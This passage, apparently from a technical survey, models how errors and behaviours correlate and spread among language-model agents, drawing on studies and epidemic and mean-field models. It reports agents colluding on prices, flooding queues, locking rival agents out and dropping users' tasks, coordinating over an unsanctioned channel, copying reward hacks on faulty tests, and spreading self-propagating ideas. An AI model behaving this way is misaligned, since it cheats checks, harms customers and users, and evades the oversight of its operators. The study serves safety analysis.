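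Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on a set of mathematics problems. Every model failed on the same 5.2% of the problems, about two and a half times the rate that a standard statistical model predicted from the pairwise correlations. The estimate rests on only 17 problems, so the exact ratio is uncertain. But an auditor who wants a bound on how often all agents fail at once should measure that rate directly, because pairwise correlations don't determine it.

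### Shared blind spots or hard questions

AI models may also fail together simply because some questions are hard. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (Jo, Garg and Raghavan, 2026) uses a model of test-taking from psychology that lets difficulty vary by question. Once difficulty could vary, much of the excess correlation on two leaderboards disappeared, and some became slightly negative. Jo and colleagues conclude that any estimate of excess correlation depends on the baseline the analyst chooses.

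The measured correlation also depends on which models the analyst compares. Jo and colleagues infer a question's difficulty from which models miss it, so if every model in the sample shares a weakness, the questions that expose it look hard. When they included only OpenAI's models, the correlation between those models fell to the level of noise. It reappeared as they added models from other developers. Finding no excess correlation among similar models is therefore weak evidence that they are independent.

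Kohli avoided this circularity by measuring each item's difficulty by how much 100 human annotators disagreed about it. On the main dataset, this measure of difficulty explained only about 7% of the panel's shortfall. But items that people find easy may still be hard for language models in general, so this doesn't settle what the models share.

A batch of hard tasks and a blind spot shared by the models both raise every team's error rate at once, so the difference between them matters little to an operator forecasting a total. It matters more for choosing a remedy, because replacing some of the models won't help with questions that are hard for all of them.

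### What mixing model families achieves

The obvious remedy is to build a system from models of different families. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, tested this remedy on 15 open models that judged whether claims were true. They read the judgements from the models' internal activations as well as their answers. The table compares their result from one method of reading activations with the results of Begin and colleagues, Chen and Kohli. The last column assumes that every pair among ten agents has the correlation shown.

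| Source and task | Correlation for similar pairs | Correlation across families | Ten agents count as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Begin and colleagues, common misconceptions | 0.68 (copies of one model) | 0.40 | 1.4, rising to 2.2 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, true and false claims | 0.36 (same family) | 0.26 | 2.4, rising to 3.0 |
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 (same family) | 0.46 | 1.7, rising to 1.9 |
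| Chen, harder questions | 0.40 (same family) | 0.38 | 2.2, rising to 2.3 |
| Kohli, relations between sentences | 0.44 (same family) | 0.39 | 2.0, rising to 2.2 |

Correlations from different tasks aren't strictly comparable, but mixing lowered the correlation in every row. The largest drop is in the only row that starts from copies of one model, so most of the benefit may come from no longer using identical agents, and less from choosing a model by another company. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most similar pairs combined models from different families, and the closest pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

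Even a real drop in correlation may do little to prevent shared mistakes. If two checkers wrongly accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the probability that both accept the same false claim is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two checkers each accept 10% of false claims and r is 0.36, both accept the same false claim 4.2% of the time. Replacing one with an equally accurate checker from another family, so that r falls to 0.26, lowers this to 3.3%. But if the new checker accepts 15% of false claims, the rate is 4.3%, slightly higher than with the original pair. Among Gorbett and colleagues' models, both members of a pair accepted the same false claim 9.8% of the time when they came from the same family and 8.9% when they came from different families. With a different way of reading the activations, the cross-family pairs did slightly worse.

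Mixing models works better when it doesn't require using weaker ones. Chen found that when quality was matched, a group of models with less correlated errors beat a group with more correlated errors. An operator choosing a second model should therefore compare accuracy as well as origin.

Different models may also react to the same input in the same way. In an exploratory comparison by Ezaki and colleagues, GPT-6 Sol and two Gemini models gave the same answer to the same identifier in 91% to 95% of cases, while independent choices would be expected to match in 53%. They did not test mixed groups, but these figures suggest that nearly all agents in a mixed group could still make the same choice if they shared one identifier. Giving each agent a private random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna and Gemini 3.8 Flash took part exactly when their number was below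 a third.

Changing the agents' instructions or settings can also lower the correlation. When Begin and colleagues gave ten copies of one model different roles, such as sceptic or domain expert, the correlation fell from 0.60 to 0.44 without a clear change in accuracy. Raising the temperature from 0.3 to 1.0, which makes a model's output more random, lowered the correlation from 0.85 to 0.54. At a temperature of 1.5 it fell to 0.21, but accuracy dropped from about 70% to 62%. None of these changes made the agents close to independent. Most of the tests used small models and questions about popular misconceptions, which may have raised the correlations.

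### Conversations that narrow

Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, let groups of three agents talk for up to 1,000 rounds with no set task. The agents kept using new words, but the meaning of what they wrote soon stopped moving away from where it began. Kong and colleagues measured meaning with embeddings, lists of numbers that place texts with similar meanings close together. On a scale where 0 means two embeddings point in the same direction and 1 means they are unrelated, the last 500 rounds averaged only 0.19 from the first ten. Discussions between people on Reddit, matched for topic and length, ranged more widely.

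Kong and colleagues call this narrowing semantic collapse. They tried 13 ways to prevent it, including changing the temperature, personas, memory system and group size, and mixing model families within a group. None reliably restored diversity. Training a model to produce more diverse output made separate runs differ more, but mainly because each run ended up repeating its own nonsense.

The narrowing didn't require messages between agents. A single model that kept reading its own output levelled off in a similar way, so an operator can't count on separating agents to prevent it. A likely cause is that text already in the context makes similar text more probable. Different models still wrote differently enough late in a run for a classifier to identify which one had written a passage, so mixed groups keep some variety between their members.

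These conversations had no task and received no outside information. An agent that repairs software gets new information every time it runs a test, which may keep its work from narrowing in this way. Where narrowing occurs, it might make some aggregates easier to predict. A simple curve fitted to the first 50 rounds forecast how far each model's conversations would end up from their starting point, with an average error of 0.06. That error is sizeable compared with the average distance of about 0.2, but the start of a run did contain some information about its end.

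### A queue with too little room

Unlike a shared model, shared surroundings allow one agent's actions to affect another through something they both use.

Suppose a server accepts 100 jobs a minute. If 45 agents each send two jobs a minute, all 90 get through and no agent affects any other, so an operator who measured the coupling between agents at this load would find none. If 60 agents do the same, the server turns away 20 of their 120 jobs. An agent can then improve its own chances by sending each job ten times, which lowers the chances of the others. If all 60 agents do this, the server receives 1,200 requests a minute and still accepts only 100.

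Anthropic observed something similar when it asked agents to manage job queues on a system with limited capacity. With no other way to coordinate, the agents soon ran programs that sent requests 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, of which the system accepted 117. The agents' similarity probably made the competition for the queue worse, since similar agents facing the same shortage tend to find the same solution. Anthropic suggests a central forum where agents could agree on rules, but notes that its success would depend on the agents' instructions and the model's tendency to cooperate.

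The queue fits Simon's second proposition well in that each agent depends on the others only through the total number of requests. But the effect of that total is nonlinear. One more job harms nobody until the total reaches 100 a minute, after which every extra job displaces another. An operator who watches the total can foresee this change only if they also know the server's capacity and how agents respond to a refusal.

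### Sellers who watch one another's prices

A market price is another aggregate that can connect agents. Anthropic ran a pricing game with three to eight agents as sellers, all with the same wholesale cost and each trying to maximise its own profit. In the simplest economic theory of such a market, sellers undercut each other until the price is close to cost. When the agents had a private channel, they explicitly agreed on minimum prices by the third round. After Anthropic removed every direct channel, the agents still used a public list of offers to match each other's prices to the penny.

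When prices are public, sellers can keep them high without any agreement. Suppose n sellers share the profits of a high price equally. One of them can undercut the rest and take the whole profit for one round, but the others will see this and start a price war that ends everyone's profits. If each round's profit is worth δ times as much as the previous round's, undercutting doesn't pay as long as δ is at least 1 − 1/n. That minimum is about 0.67 for three sellers and 0.875 for eight. Patient sellers can therefore keep prices high even in fairly large groups, if everyone can see when someone undercuts.

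Anthropic's sellers may also have chosen similar prices because they reasoned alike. Removing the private channels but keeping the public list can't distinguish this from sellers responding to each other's prices. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) explains that mixing models should make collusion harder because sellers must find a common price and predict how rivals will react, and both are easier if the rivals follow the same decision rule. Yet some of its agents came to lead on price and others to follow, without being told who should lead.

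*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) likewise reports that differences between agents generally weaken collusion, but that a difference in model size alone does not. A larger model can set a high price while a smaller one follows it. Mixing different agents therefore reduces collusion only if they differ in something that affects their pricing, such as how much they value future profits. A regulator couldn't conclude that two sellers price independently just because they use different models.

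The sellers' behaviour may still be easy to predict in aggregate. If they all match one price, that price predicts the next round better than a full record of their messages would. But that price harms customers, and an auditor who checks each seller separately might find nothing wrong.

### Three sets of instructions for one codebase

A queue and a price each connect agents through one number, but in a codebase, a particular change can matter more than any total. Anthropic told three copies of the same model to port one program, each to a different programming language. At the start, no agent knew about the others. Anthropic ran 120 episodes per model, each lasting up to four hours.

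With every model, the agents soon took one another's work for deliberate interference and began to obstruct one another. With Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most episodes either ended with one agent shutting the others out or never settled, and dozens of conflicts per model remained unresolved. Most episodes with Opus 4.8 and the two Mythos models settled within two hours. With Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce that all three agents accepted.

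The final outcomes omit some of what happened earlier. In some episodes with Mythos Preview and Mythos 5, one agent ended the conflict by force, then reversed this before the truce. An auditor who recorded only the outcome would count such an episode as peaceful, even though two of the three users had for a time an agent that couldn't do its job. In several Mythos 5 episodes, the agents held a performance contest between the languages, and the losers gave up the tasks their users had set them. The truce resolved the conflict, but a human might have resolved it differently.

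A diagram of the system at the start would have shown three agents with no links between them. Their instructions coupled them strongly, because each agent's success undid the work of the other two. If all three had been given the same target language, the shared program might have coupled them much more weakly.

### Links that appear after deployment

Agents can also create links that their operators never intended. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that in a 2026 incident, roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents meant to work in isolation found a shared channel. Anderson, in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, describes this as unsanctioned coordination.

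The theorem's table of weights, A, can therefore go out of date while the system runs. In the symmetric four-agent example, each team gives the other 1% of its weight, and the gap between the team averages starts at 0.50. These weights were measured with perfect accuracy, and they predict a gap of 0.33 after 20 rounds. Suppose that after round 10 the teams start sharing a file, which raises the weight they give each other to 10%. The gap then shrinks by 20% per round instead of 2%, and after round 20 it is 0.04 rather than the predicted 0.33.

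A common cause in shared surroundings can also affect agents that have nothing else in common. Anderson warns that something in a widely used codebase or website could make all the agents that encounter it misbehave at about the same time. Using a mix of models would help only if some of them reacted differently. The risk depends on what the agents can read and change, which may be far more than the diagram shows them exchanging.

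Anthropic's results may not generalise far, because it designed the experiments to make agents interact. The queue had too little capacity, the sellers had identical costs, and the three programmers could not all succeed. Anthropic expects agents in ordinary use to vary more, because they will have different histories and won't all run on Claude, but it still expects them to behave more alike than people would in the same situation. It based the codebase test on behaviour it had seen in real deployments, so such conflicts are not purely artificial.

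The newer models' truces are encouraging because they show that agents can recognise when their instructions conflict and stop escalating. But Anthropic found that greater capability did not by itself make agents more cooperative. The Mythos models often locked the others out before agreeing to a truce, and a more capable agent can do this faster. Even if most conflicts end in a truce, an operator still needs to know how much damage the agents can do before they reach one.

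## How a local error spreads through a system of agents

The damage from one agent's mistake depends on how many other agents adopt it before something corrects it. The Simon-Ando theorem is a poor guide here because it models averaging, which dilutes an opinion as it spreads. An agent that passes on a false claim still holds it, and the next agent may repeat it just as firmly. Epidemic models describe this kind of spread, and they contain a threshold that separates errors that die out from errors that take over a team.

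### The condition for growth

*From Spark to Fire* (Xie, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) adapts an epidemic model to track one false claim among language-model agents. In every round, an agent that doesn't hold the claim has probability β of adopting it from each neighbour that does. An agent that holds the claim has probability δ of dropping it, for example because it forgets the claim, notices the mistake or checks a source.

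Let s_i be the probability that agent i holds the claim. Neighbour j fails to pass it on with probability 1 − βs_j. If the neighbours act independently, the probability that all of them fail is the product of these terms, so

new s_i = (1 − δ)s_i + (1 − s_i)[1 − ∏(1 − βs_j)].

The first term covers an agent that already held the claim and keeps it, and the second covers an agent that newly adopts it.

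While few agents hold the claim, 1 − s_i is close to 1. The square bracket is close to β times the sum of the neighbours' probabilities, because two neighbours rarely hold the claim at once. The equation is then approximately linear:

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ)I + βA] s(t).

Here A has a 1 wherever one agent reads another's messages and a 0 elsewhere, and I is the table that leaves every number unchanged. As in the Simon-Ando theorem, each pattern grows or fades by a fixed factor. The largest factor is 1 − δ + βρ(A), where ρ(A) is the largest eigenvalue of A. The claim spreads at first if this factor exceeds 1, which means that

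βρ(A) > δ.

In a team where every agent reads every other, ρ(A) is one less than the number of agents, so it is 4 in a team of five. If a hub exchanges messages with four workers who don't read each other, ρ(A) is 2. In a one-way chain it is 0, because a claim passed down the chain never returns to an earlier agent.

In a fully linked team of five with β = δ = 0.1, βρ(A) is 0.4, four times δ, and the claim initially spreads by about 30% per round. In the model, if one agent holds the claim at the start, the share of holders reaches 70% after 15 rounds and settles at about 72%. At that level, each agent that doesn't hold the claim has a 26% chance of adopting it in a round, so about 7% of the team adopts it each round, which balances the 7% that drops it.

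With β = 0.02, βρ(A) is 0.08, and the claim dies out. Once few agents hold the claim, their share shrinks by only about 2% per round, so it takes about 34 rounds to halve. If the team grows to seven, ρ(A) rises to 6 and βρ(A) to 0.12, which is enough for the claim to spread. As in May's condition for ecosystems, adding members can destabilise a system whose links don't weaken as it grows.

### Estimates for four layouts

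Xie and colleagues estimated β and δ from groups of five agents that worked for five rounds, with 20 runs for each layout. They tracked a meaningless codeword rather than a false claim, and counted an agent as a holder if its output contained the codeword.

| Layout | ρ(A) | β | δ | Agents reached by the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centralised: a hub and four workers | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 100% |
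| Layered: a one-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 92% |
| Layered, with a few links back | Depends on which links | 0.85 | 0.020 | 82% |
| Decentralised: all agents linked | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 98% |

The centralised and decentralised layouts meet the growth condition by a wide margin. In the decentralised one, βρ(A) is 1.48, about 60 times δ.

The chain doesn't meet the condition, since βρ(A) is 0, yet the codeword reached 92% of the agents. The condition concerns whether a claim can persist by circulating in loops, and a one-way chain has none. The claim would eventually fade, but with δ at 0.005, an agent keeps it for 200 rounds on average, and the experiment lasted five. For a short pipeline, the chance of passing a claim on at each step is therefore more informative than ρ(A).

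The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because Xie and colleagues fitted two parameters to only four points on each curve. An agent can also copy a codeword without accepting any claim as true. When the researchers fitted the model to runs with false claims in realistic tasks, its typical error rose from 3–7 percentage points to about 17. They describe the growth condition as a heuristic for early analysis rather than a calibrated predictor of risk.

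Using the same β for every link also hides differences between links. In LangGraph, arranged as a supervisor with workers, errors that started with the supervisor reached every agent, while errors that started with a worker reached 10% of agents on average. In CrewAI, which had the same layout, the figures were 100% and 16%. Workers evidently accepted errors from supervisors more readily than the reverse.

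An operator might estimate β by testing agents one at a time, as researchers have done to forecast how far posts spread among agents. These results suggest testing each role and direction separately.

### One weak link between two teams

Suppose the team with β = δ = 0.1 has one link to another team of five. In each round that the agent at the sending end holds the claim, it passes the claim across with probability 0.01, which makes this link a tenth as strong as those inside the teams. Once the first team has settled, this agent holds the claim 72% of the time, so the claim crosses with probability 0.0072 per round and the average wait is about 140 rounds.

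Both of Simon's propositions fit this example quite well. The first team settles in about 15 rounds, long before it is likely to affect the second. After that, the second team depends on the first mainly through an aggregate, the share of agents that hold the claim.

Weakening the link now delays its effect on the second team but no longer makes that effect small. Halving its strength to 0.005 doubles the average wait to about 280 rounds. The second team still settles at 72% once the claim takes hold, because that level depends on β and δ inside the team.

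Suppose the agents in the second team have β = 0.02 instead. The claim still crosses the link, but it keeps dying out on the other side, and on average only about 5% of the second team holds it at any time. Weak links delay the spread of an error, but whether it is contained depends on correction inside teams. The delay helps only if someone intervenes before the error crosses. If an operator removes the claim from the first team within 50 rounds after it has settled there, the chance that it has not yet crossed is about 70%.

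These figures describe averages, and a small team can get rid of the claim by chance. If we treat each adoption and correction as a chance event, the first team does so without help after about 270 rounds on average, and about one time in three it does so before the link has passed the claim on. A larger team with the same β and δ is much less likely to recover by chance.

### Checking the threshold team by team

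An operator would like to test each team separately rather than the whole system. *Effect of the Interconnected Network Structure on the Epidemic Threshold* (Wang, Li and D'Agostino, 2013) derives a threshold for two connected networks that shows when this is reasonable. An infection spreads if β/δ exceeds 1/λ, where λ is the largest eigenvalue of the combined system, with the links between networks scaled by their relative strength. A weak link in each direction between our two teams raises λ from 4 to 4.02. This lowers the critical value of β/δ only from 0.250 to 0.249, so testing the teams separately gives almost the right answer.

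How much a weak link matters also depends on how close the other network is to its own threshold. *Effect of Coupling on the Epidemic Threshold in Interconnected Complex Networks* (2012) gives a numerical example with networks of 500 and 100 nodes. With a coupling of 0.01, the smaller network had to be at 92.5% of its own threshold to halve the larger one's threshold, but with a coupling of 0.2, 5% was enough. An operator who relies on weak links therefore has most reason to worry about teams linked to one that is close to its own threshold.

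Testing teams separately fails to show whether an error will spread through the whole system when many weak links connect the teams. Suppose 100 teams of five share a forum, and each agent passes claims to each outsider at one hundredth the rate it does to each teammate. Each agent has 495 outsiders, so λ rises from 4 to 8.95. With β = 0.02 and δ = 0.1, every team is below the threshold on its own (0.02 × 4 = 0.08), but the whole forum is well above it (0.02 × 8.95 = 0.179).

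### Tracking where claims came from

Xie and colleagues also built a defence that leaves the links between agents in place and checks the messages sent over them. It splits each message into single claims and compares them with a record of confirmed ones. Supported claims pass, and claims that contradict the record go back to the agent that wrote them, along with the conflicting evidence. If the record neither supports nor contradicts a claim, the defence either passes it on with a warning label or checks it further first.

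The defence has three settings, which differ in how many unsettled claims they check. On average, the final output was free of the false claim in 89% of runs with the fastest setting and 94% with the strictest, compared with 32% when agents reviewed their own messages. Some results were weaker, and for one combination of framework and type of attack, the fastest setting kept the output clean in only 58% of runs. The strictest setting used about 58,000 tokens per safely completed task, compared with 21,000 for the fastest.

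Detecting false claims did little on its own. When Xie and colleagues kept the checks but removed the step that blocks claims and sends them back, only 3% of final outputs were clean, compared with 2% without any defence.

The fitted values suggest that the defence slows errors more than it eliminates them. With the strictest setting, β in a LangGraph group of four agents fell from 0.42 to 0.04, and the share of agents reached fell from 80% to 4%. But βρ(A) was still 0.07 above δ. In the model, the number of agents holding the error would at first double about every ten rounds, so an error that barely spreads in a short deployment could still spread widely in a long one. The fitted δ also fell to zero, although Xie and colleagues designed the defence to increase correction. This may be because few agents adopted the claim, which left little data on how often they drop it.

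### When chains dampen errors

Passing work along a chain can also remove errors. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had two or three agents, one after another, answer a question about a subject such as photosynthesis or the Roman Empire. Each agent saw the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers split the answers into claims and scored the claims from 0 (full factual support) to 1 (no support). Across 250 chains of three agents, the average score fell from 0.42 to 0.27.

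Part of this drop probably comes from differences between the models rather than from the chain. The reported averages imply that GPT-5.3, the worst-scoring of the three models, always wrote first in these runs, and that Llama 3 70B, the best-scoring, always wrote last in chains of three. When Jamshidi and colleagues tested other orders, chains that ended with GPT-5.3 had a final score of about 0.33, compared with 0.42 for a single agent. Revision by several agents therefore still seems to help, but the improvement is closer to a fifth than to the third or more that the main comparison suggests.

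Jamshidi and colleagues followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, left 21% as unsupported as before, and made 7% worse. Most of the rest were deletions, and some were true claims that the next agent distorted or removed. Over the three-agent chain, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. An operator who tracked only the score for unsupported claims would see a clear improvement and miss the drop in accuracy.

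Jamshidi and colleagues model a chain of agents with a linear equation in which each agent's score is α times the previous agent's score, plus a contribution c from the question itself and some random variation. If α lies between −1 and 1, the effect of an early error fades and the average score settles at c/(1 − α), which is zero only if c is zero. With α = 0.5 and c = 0.1, the average settles at 0.2 no matter how many more agents are added. They leave estimating α to future work and report results only for chains of two and three agents, so it is unclear how longer chains behave.

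This result probably differs from the chain in which a codeword reached 92% of agents because the agents were passing on a different kind of information. An agent that knows some biology can recognise a false claim about photosynthesis, but it has no grounds to reject a meaningless codeword. If so, β is low for errors the receiving agent can check and high for those it can't, such as another team's false report that a test has passed. An operator who measures β with general-knowledge questions may therefore underestimate how far internal misinformation would spread.

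### Cheating that spreads by example

A way of behaving can also spread between agents. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. The agents worked on programming problems in which one test was faulty, so correct code failed it. The instructions forbade writing code to get round the tests. An honest agent could submit correct code and fail, or report the fault.

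When GPT-5.6 Luna agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams that shared a record of their submissions, 94% of agents cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours. One agent in each network always cheated, and nothing was marked as accepted. Among agents with at least one neighbour that cheated, 44% also cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. On the first of two problems, when the honest agents posted no warnings, the cheating rate reached 30% by the last round.

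Some networks were clustered, so that an agent's neighbours were also neighbours of each other, and others had random links. Cheating reached 26% in the clustered networks and 34% in the random ones, but the experiment had little power to detect a difference of this size. Clustering can slow the spread, since neighbours keep exposing the same agents, but it doesn't change the growth condition, because ρ(A) is 6 whenever every agent reads six others.

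The task made a much larger difference. On the second problem, no agent copied the cheat in 3,055 submissions, even though the networks again included an agent that always cheated. An estimate of β from one task can therefore be badly wrong for another, even with the same model and instructions.

Vaid's results also cast doubt on the assumption that each neighbour adds an independent chance of adoption. With GPT-5.6 Terra, 17% of agents cheated when the record contained no accepted cheat, 58% when it contained one and 68% when it contained three. If each cheat had an independent effect, three would have raised the rate to about 89%. Instead, most of the increase came from the first. A single message over a weak link may therefore persuade an agent almost as well as several teammates would.

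Correction worked best when it came early. In teams of agents that saw one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 cheated without a warning, 12 of 80 after one honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, and 2 of 80 after two warnings. But when the cheat was already marked as accepted in the record, 82% still cheated after a warning. Review by an AI helped only partly. The reviewer rejected the cheat in nearly every case, but 34% of agents cheated afterwards. The rejected code remained visible and showed them how to pass the test.

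Replacing an agent also removed much of the effect. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and then started a new problem in the same conversation cheated 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents whose first record was empty. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Starting new agents regularly might therefore help contain this kind of error, as long as the notes they inherit don't carry it.

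In one experiment, a third of agents cheated in the first round, when the shared record was still empty, so no arrangement of links would have prevented all the cheating. Vaid traced this early cheating to a sentence in the instructions stating that code passing the visible tests would be accepted. The sentence was a common cause, because every agent received it directly rather than through another agent.

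Models also differed greatly. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid notes that, in a different setting, Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did. One model's resistance in one experiment is therefore weak evidence about its whole model family.

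### Ideas optimised to spread

*Mind Viruses* (Papadopoulos, Shah and colleagues, 2026) reports a harder test, which used an evolutionary method to find ideas that agents would adopt and pass on. It concludes that the risk is "real but currently limited".

In teams of six coding agents, adoption of an idea depended heavily on which agents could contact each other. It was low when the first agent could contact only one teammate, who then had to pass the idea to everyone else. In a second experiment, pairs of agents met briefly and lost their conversation history between meetings, so an idea survived only if an agent wrote it into a file. By the growth condition, an idea that an agent passes on with probability p per meeting spreads exponentially when each agent meets more than about 1/p others. When an agent had saved the idea in the file that the software automatically adds to its instructions,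 p was 55%, so two meetings would be enough. When the idea was in another file, p was 17%, so it would take six.

Adding a short warning about self-spreading ideas to an agent's instructions made the agent almost immune to them, even when Papadopoulos and colleagues selected ideas to overcome the warning. Warned agents often also persuaded the agent that had contacted them to delete the idea. Agents with tasks to do were less likely to pass ideas on, mostly because their work distracted them. In an imitation of a social network for agents, the only idea from the evolutionary method that spread successfully was a hybrid that partly relied on conventional malware.

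Susceptibility varied greatly between models, and capability alone did not explain the differences. GPT-5.4 was about as susceptible as the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 to ideas that called for a particular action, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 was immune to them.

These findings may not apply to ordinary mistakes. A warning can describe what a self-spreading idea looks like, because such an idea includes a request to pass it on. An incorrect file path or a misread test result includes no such request, and an agent that distrusted every routine report could not do its job.

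Anderson also suggests that realistic spread may be hard to simulate. When OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation, at least one reasoned that it should continue because its peers were continuing. It is unclear how much the agents influenced each other, since those that found the shared message board were probably already looking for ways to cheat. OpenAI cleared the board without noticing what it was, and the agents later set it up again. In the model, a single clean-up lowers the number of holders but leaves β and δ unchanged, so growth can resume from any holder that remains.

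### What carries over from coupled infrastructure

Researchers studied cascades in power grids and other infrastructure before systems of language-model agents existed. *Catastrophic cascade of failures in interdependent networks* (Buldyrev, Parshani and colleagues, 2009) describes two networks in which every node needs a partner in the other, as a power station needs a computer to control it and the computer needs electricity. A node fails if its partner fails or if it is cut off from the largest cluster in its own network. One failure can therefore cut off other nodes, whose partners then fail and cut off more nodes in the other network, and so on.

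This dependence makes the system fragile and its collapse abrupt. In a single random network with an average of four links per node, a large cluster shrinks gradually as nodes are lost and disappears only when 75% are gone. When two such networks depend on each other, about 31% of the nodes still work after an initial loss of just under 39%, but practically none do after a slightly larger loss. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review, draws the same contrast between isolated and interdependent networks. Weaker coupling can make the collapse gradual, according to a result by Parshani and Buldyrev cited in *Cascading Failures in Interdependent Networks with Multiple Supply-Demand Links and Functionality Thresholds* (2017).

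This mechanism would apply to agents only if each depended on particular others that nothing could replace. A team might come close if its agents can't proceed without approval from one reviewer or a file that only one other agent can produce. But an operator can often start another copy of a failed agent, which isn't possible with a power station. Abrupt collapse of this kind is therefore more likely where agents depend on unique permissions, data or equipment than where they only exchange messages.

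Coupling can also prevent large cascades. Brummitt, D'Souza and Leicht (2011), in *Suppressing cascades of load in interdependent networks*, modelled nodes that each carry some load and shed it onto their neighbours when they reach capacity. When they raised the share of nodes with a link to a second network from 0.05% to 7.5%, the chance of a large cascade in the first network fell by 70%, because the second absorbed some of the excess. With still more links, the risk rose again, because the second network passed on more of its own load and the system could hold more load in total. Because they raised the total load, links that protected one network could also make the largest cascades across the two networks bigger.

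They also found that isolating a network suppresses its smallest cascades but makes the largest ones worse, much as putting out every small forest fire can lead to a large one. If a system of agents distributes work in a similar way, a long period with few small overloads would be weak evidence that a large one is unlikely.

Load sharing also applies to agents when they pass work to each other. A team with too many jobs can reduce its load by sending some to another team, so a moderate number of links may prevent an overload. False claims spread differently because an agent that passes one on also keeps it. More links can help a misinformed team only if they bring in corrections, as when the warned agents persuaded others to delete an idea.

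## Predicting the group from measurements of single agents

In the four-agent example, symmetry made the team averages predictable even when the links between the teams were strong. Mean-field theory needs less symmetry. We measure how one agent responds to the average state of the agents around it, assume that the others respond in the same way, and look for an average state that would lead the agents to produce that same average. The method often works best in groups where every agent influences every other, because no single influence among hundreds matters much.

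Physicists developed mean-field theory for magnets, in which each atom tends to point the same way as its neighbours. The theory suits language models because an experimenter can put the same agent in the same situation hundreds of times and count how often it gives each answer, which nobody can do with a person.

### An average that reproduces itself

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia (2024), in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale*, gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless labels. At each step, one agent saw a list of everyone else's current choices and then chose again. Let v be the average opinion, which is +1 if everyone prefers the first label, −1 if everyone prefers the second, and 0 if the group is evenly split. For nine of the ten models they compared, the chance that an agent chose the first label closely followed an S-shaped curve:

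P(v) = ½[1 + tanh(bv)].

The number b measures how strongly an agent follows the majority. If b is 0, the agent is equally likely to choose either option. If b is very large, it joins even the slimmest majority.

When every agent chooses the first label with probability P, the new average is P − (1 − P), which equals tanh(bv). A steady average must therefore satisfy

v = tanh(bv).

Suppose b is 0.8 and 55 of 100 agents prefer the first label, so v is 0.1. If all the agents choose again, the expected average falls to 0.080, then to 0.064 after another round, and the majority eventually disappears. If b is 1.5 instead, the expected average rises to 0.149, then to 0.220, and the majority grows until v reaches 0.86, when 93% of the agents prefer the first label. The switch from shrinking to growing happens at b = 1, a threshold much like the one for spreading errors.

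With b = 1.5 there is a second stable state at −0.86, where 93% of the agents prefer the other label. A group that starts at 55 to 45 will probably end in the first state, and one that starts at 45 to 55 will probably end in the second. If the group starts evenly split, chance determines which state it reaches, so even though we know the law exactly, we can forecast the size of the final majority but not which label it will favour. This hardly matters if the labels are two equally good file formats, but it matters a lot to an operator if they are "delete the database" and "keep it".

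### Why group size matters

De Marzo and colleagues found that, for most models, b fell as the group grew, so a value measured in a small group may not hold in a large one. They also calculated that a group reaches unanimity in a reasonable time only if b exceeds about half the natural logarithm of the number of agents. This threshold is 1.7 for 30 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. Llama 3 70B agents could meet it in groups of up to about 30, GPT-4o agents in groups of up to about 80, and GPT-4 Turbo agents in groups of up to about 1,000.

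*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) repeated the measurement with newer models and traced the decline to how well a model reads a long list. When the prompt also gave GPT-4o the number of agents on each side, b stopped falling. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 had no trouble with the list at any size. An operator could therefore change a group's behaviour by showing the agents a tally, without altering the model or the links between them.

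For a DeepSeek model, b stayed at about 1.9 in groups of every size, and Itkin concludes that the model has no critical group size. That is right if consensus means a lasting majority, since b = 1.9 sustains a majority of about 97%. Unanimity is a stricter standard, and b = 1.9 would be enough for it only in groups of up to about 45.

*Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2025) studies a game in which two randomly chosen agents each name one of two words and earn points if they match. Each agent remembers its last five interactions, which gives 1,365 possible memories, including those with fewer than five interactions at the start of the game. For each memory, Flint and colleagues extracted the probability that the model would choose each word, so they could simulate large groups without calling the model again.

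Larger groups were more predictable. In a small group, a few chance matches early on can lead the agents to adopt either word, but above a certain size the group adopts the same word every time. With GPT-4o and one pair of words, the smallest groups shown adopted the favoured word 63% of the time, and this rose to 72%, 98% and 100% as the groups grew. The size needed to always get the same word ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

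An agent's first choice was a poor guide to the winner. Choosing between "her" and "his", groups running on Qwen and Phi settled on "her", while groups running on GPT-4o and Llama settled on "his", although single agents of all four models started with nearly identical preferences. What mattered was how they responded after matches and mismatches. The mean-field equation therefore tracks the share of agents with each memory:

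x_k = Σ_i Σ_j x_i x_j P_k(i, j).

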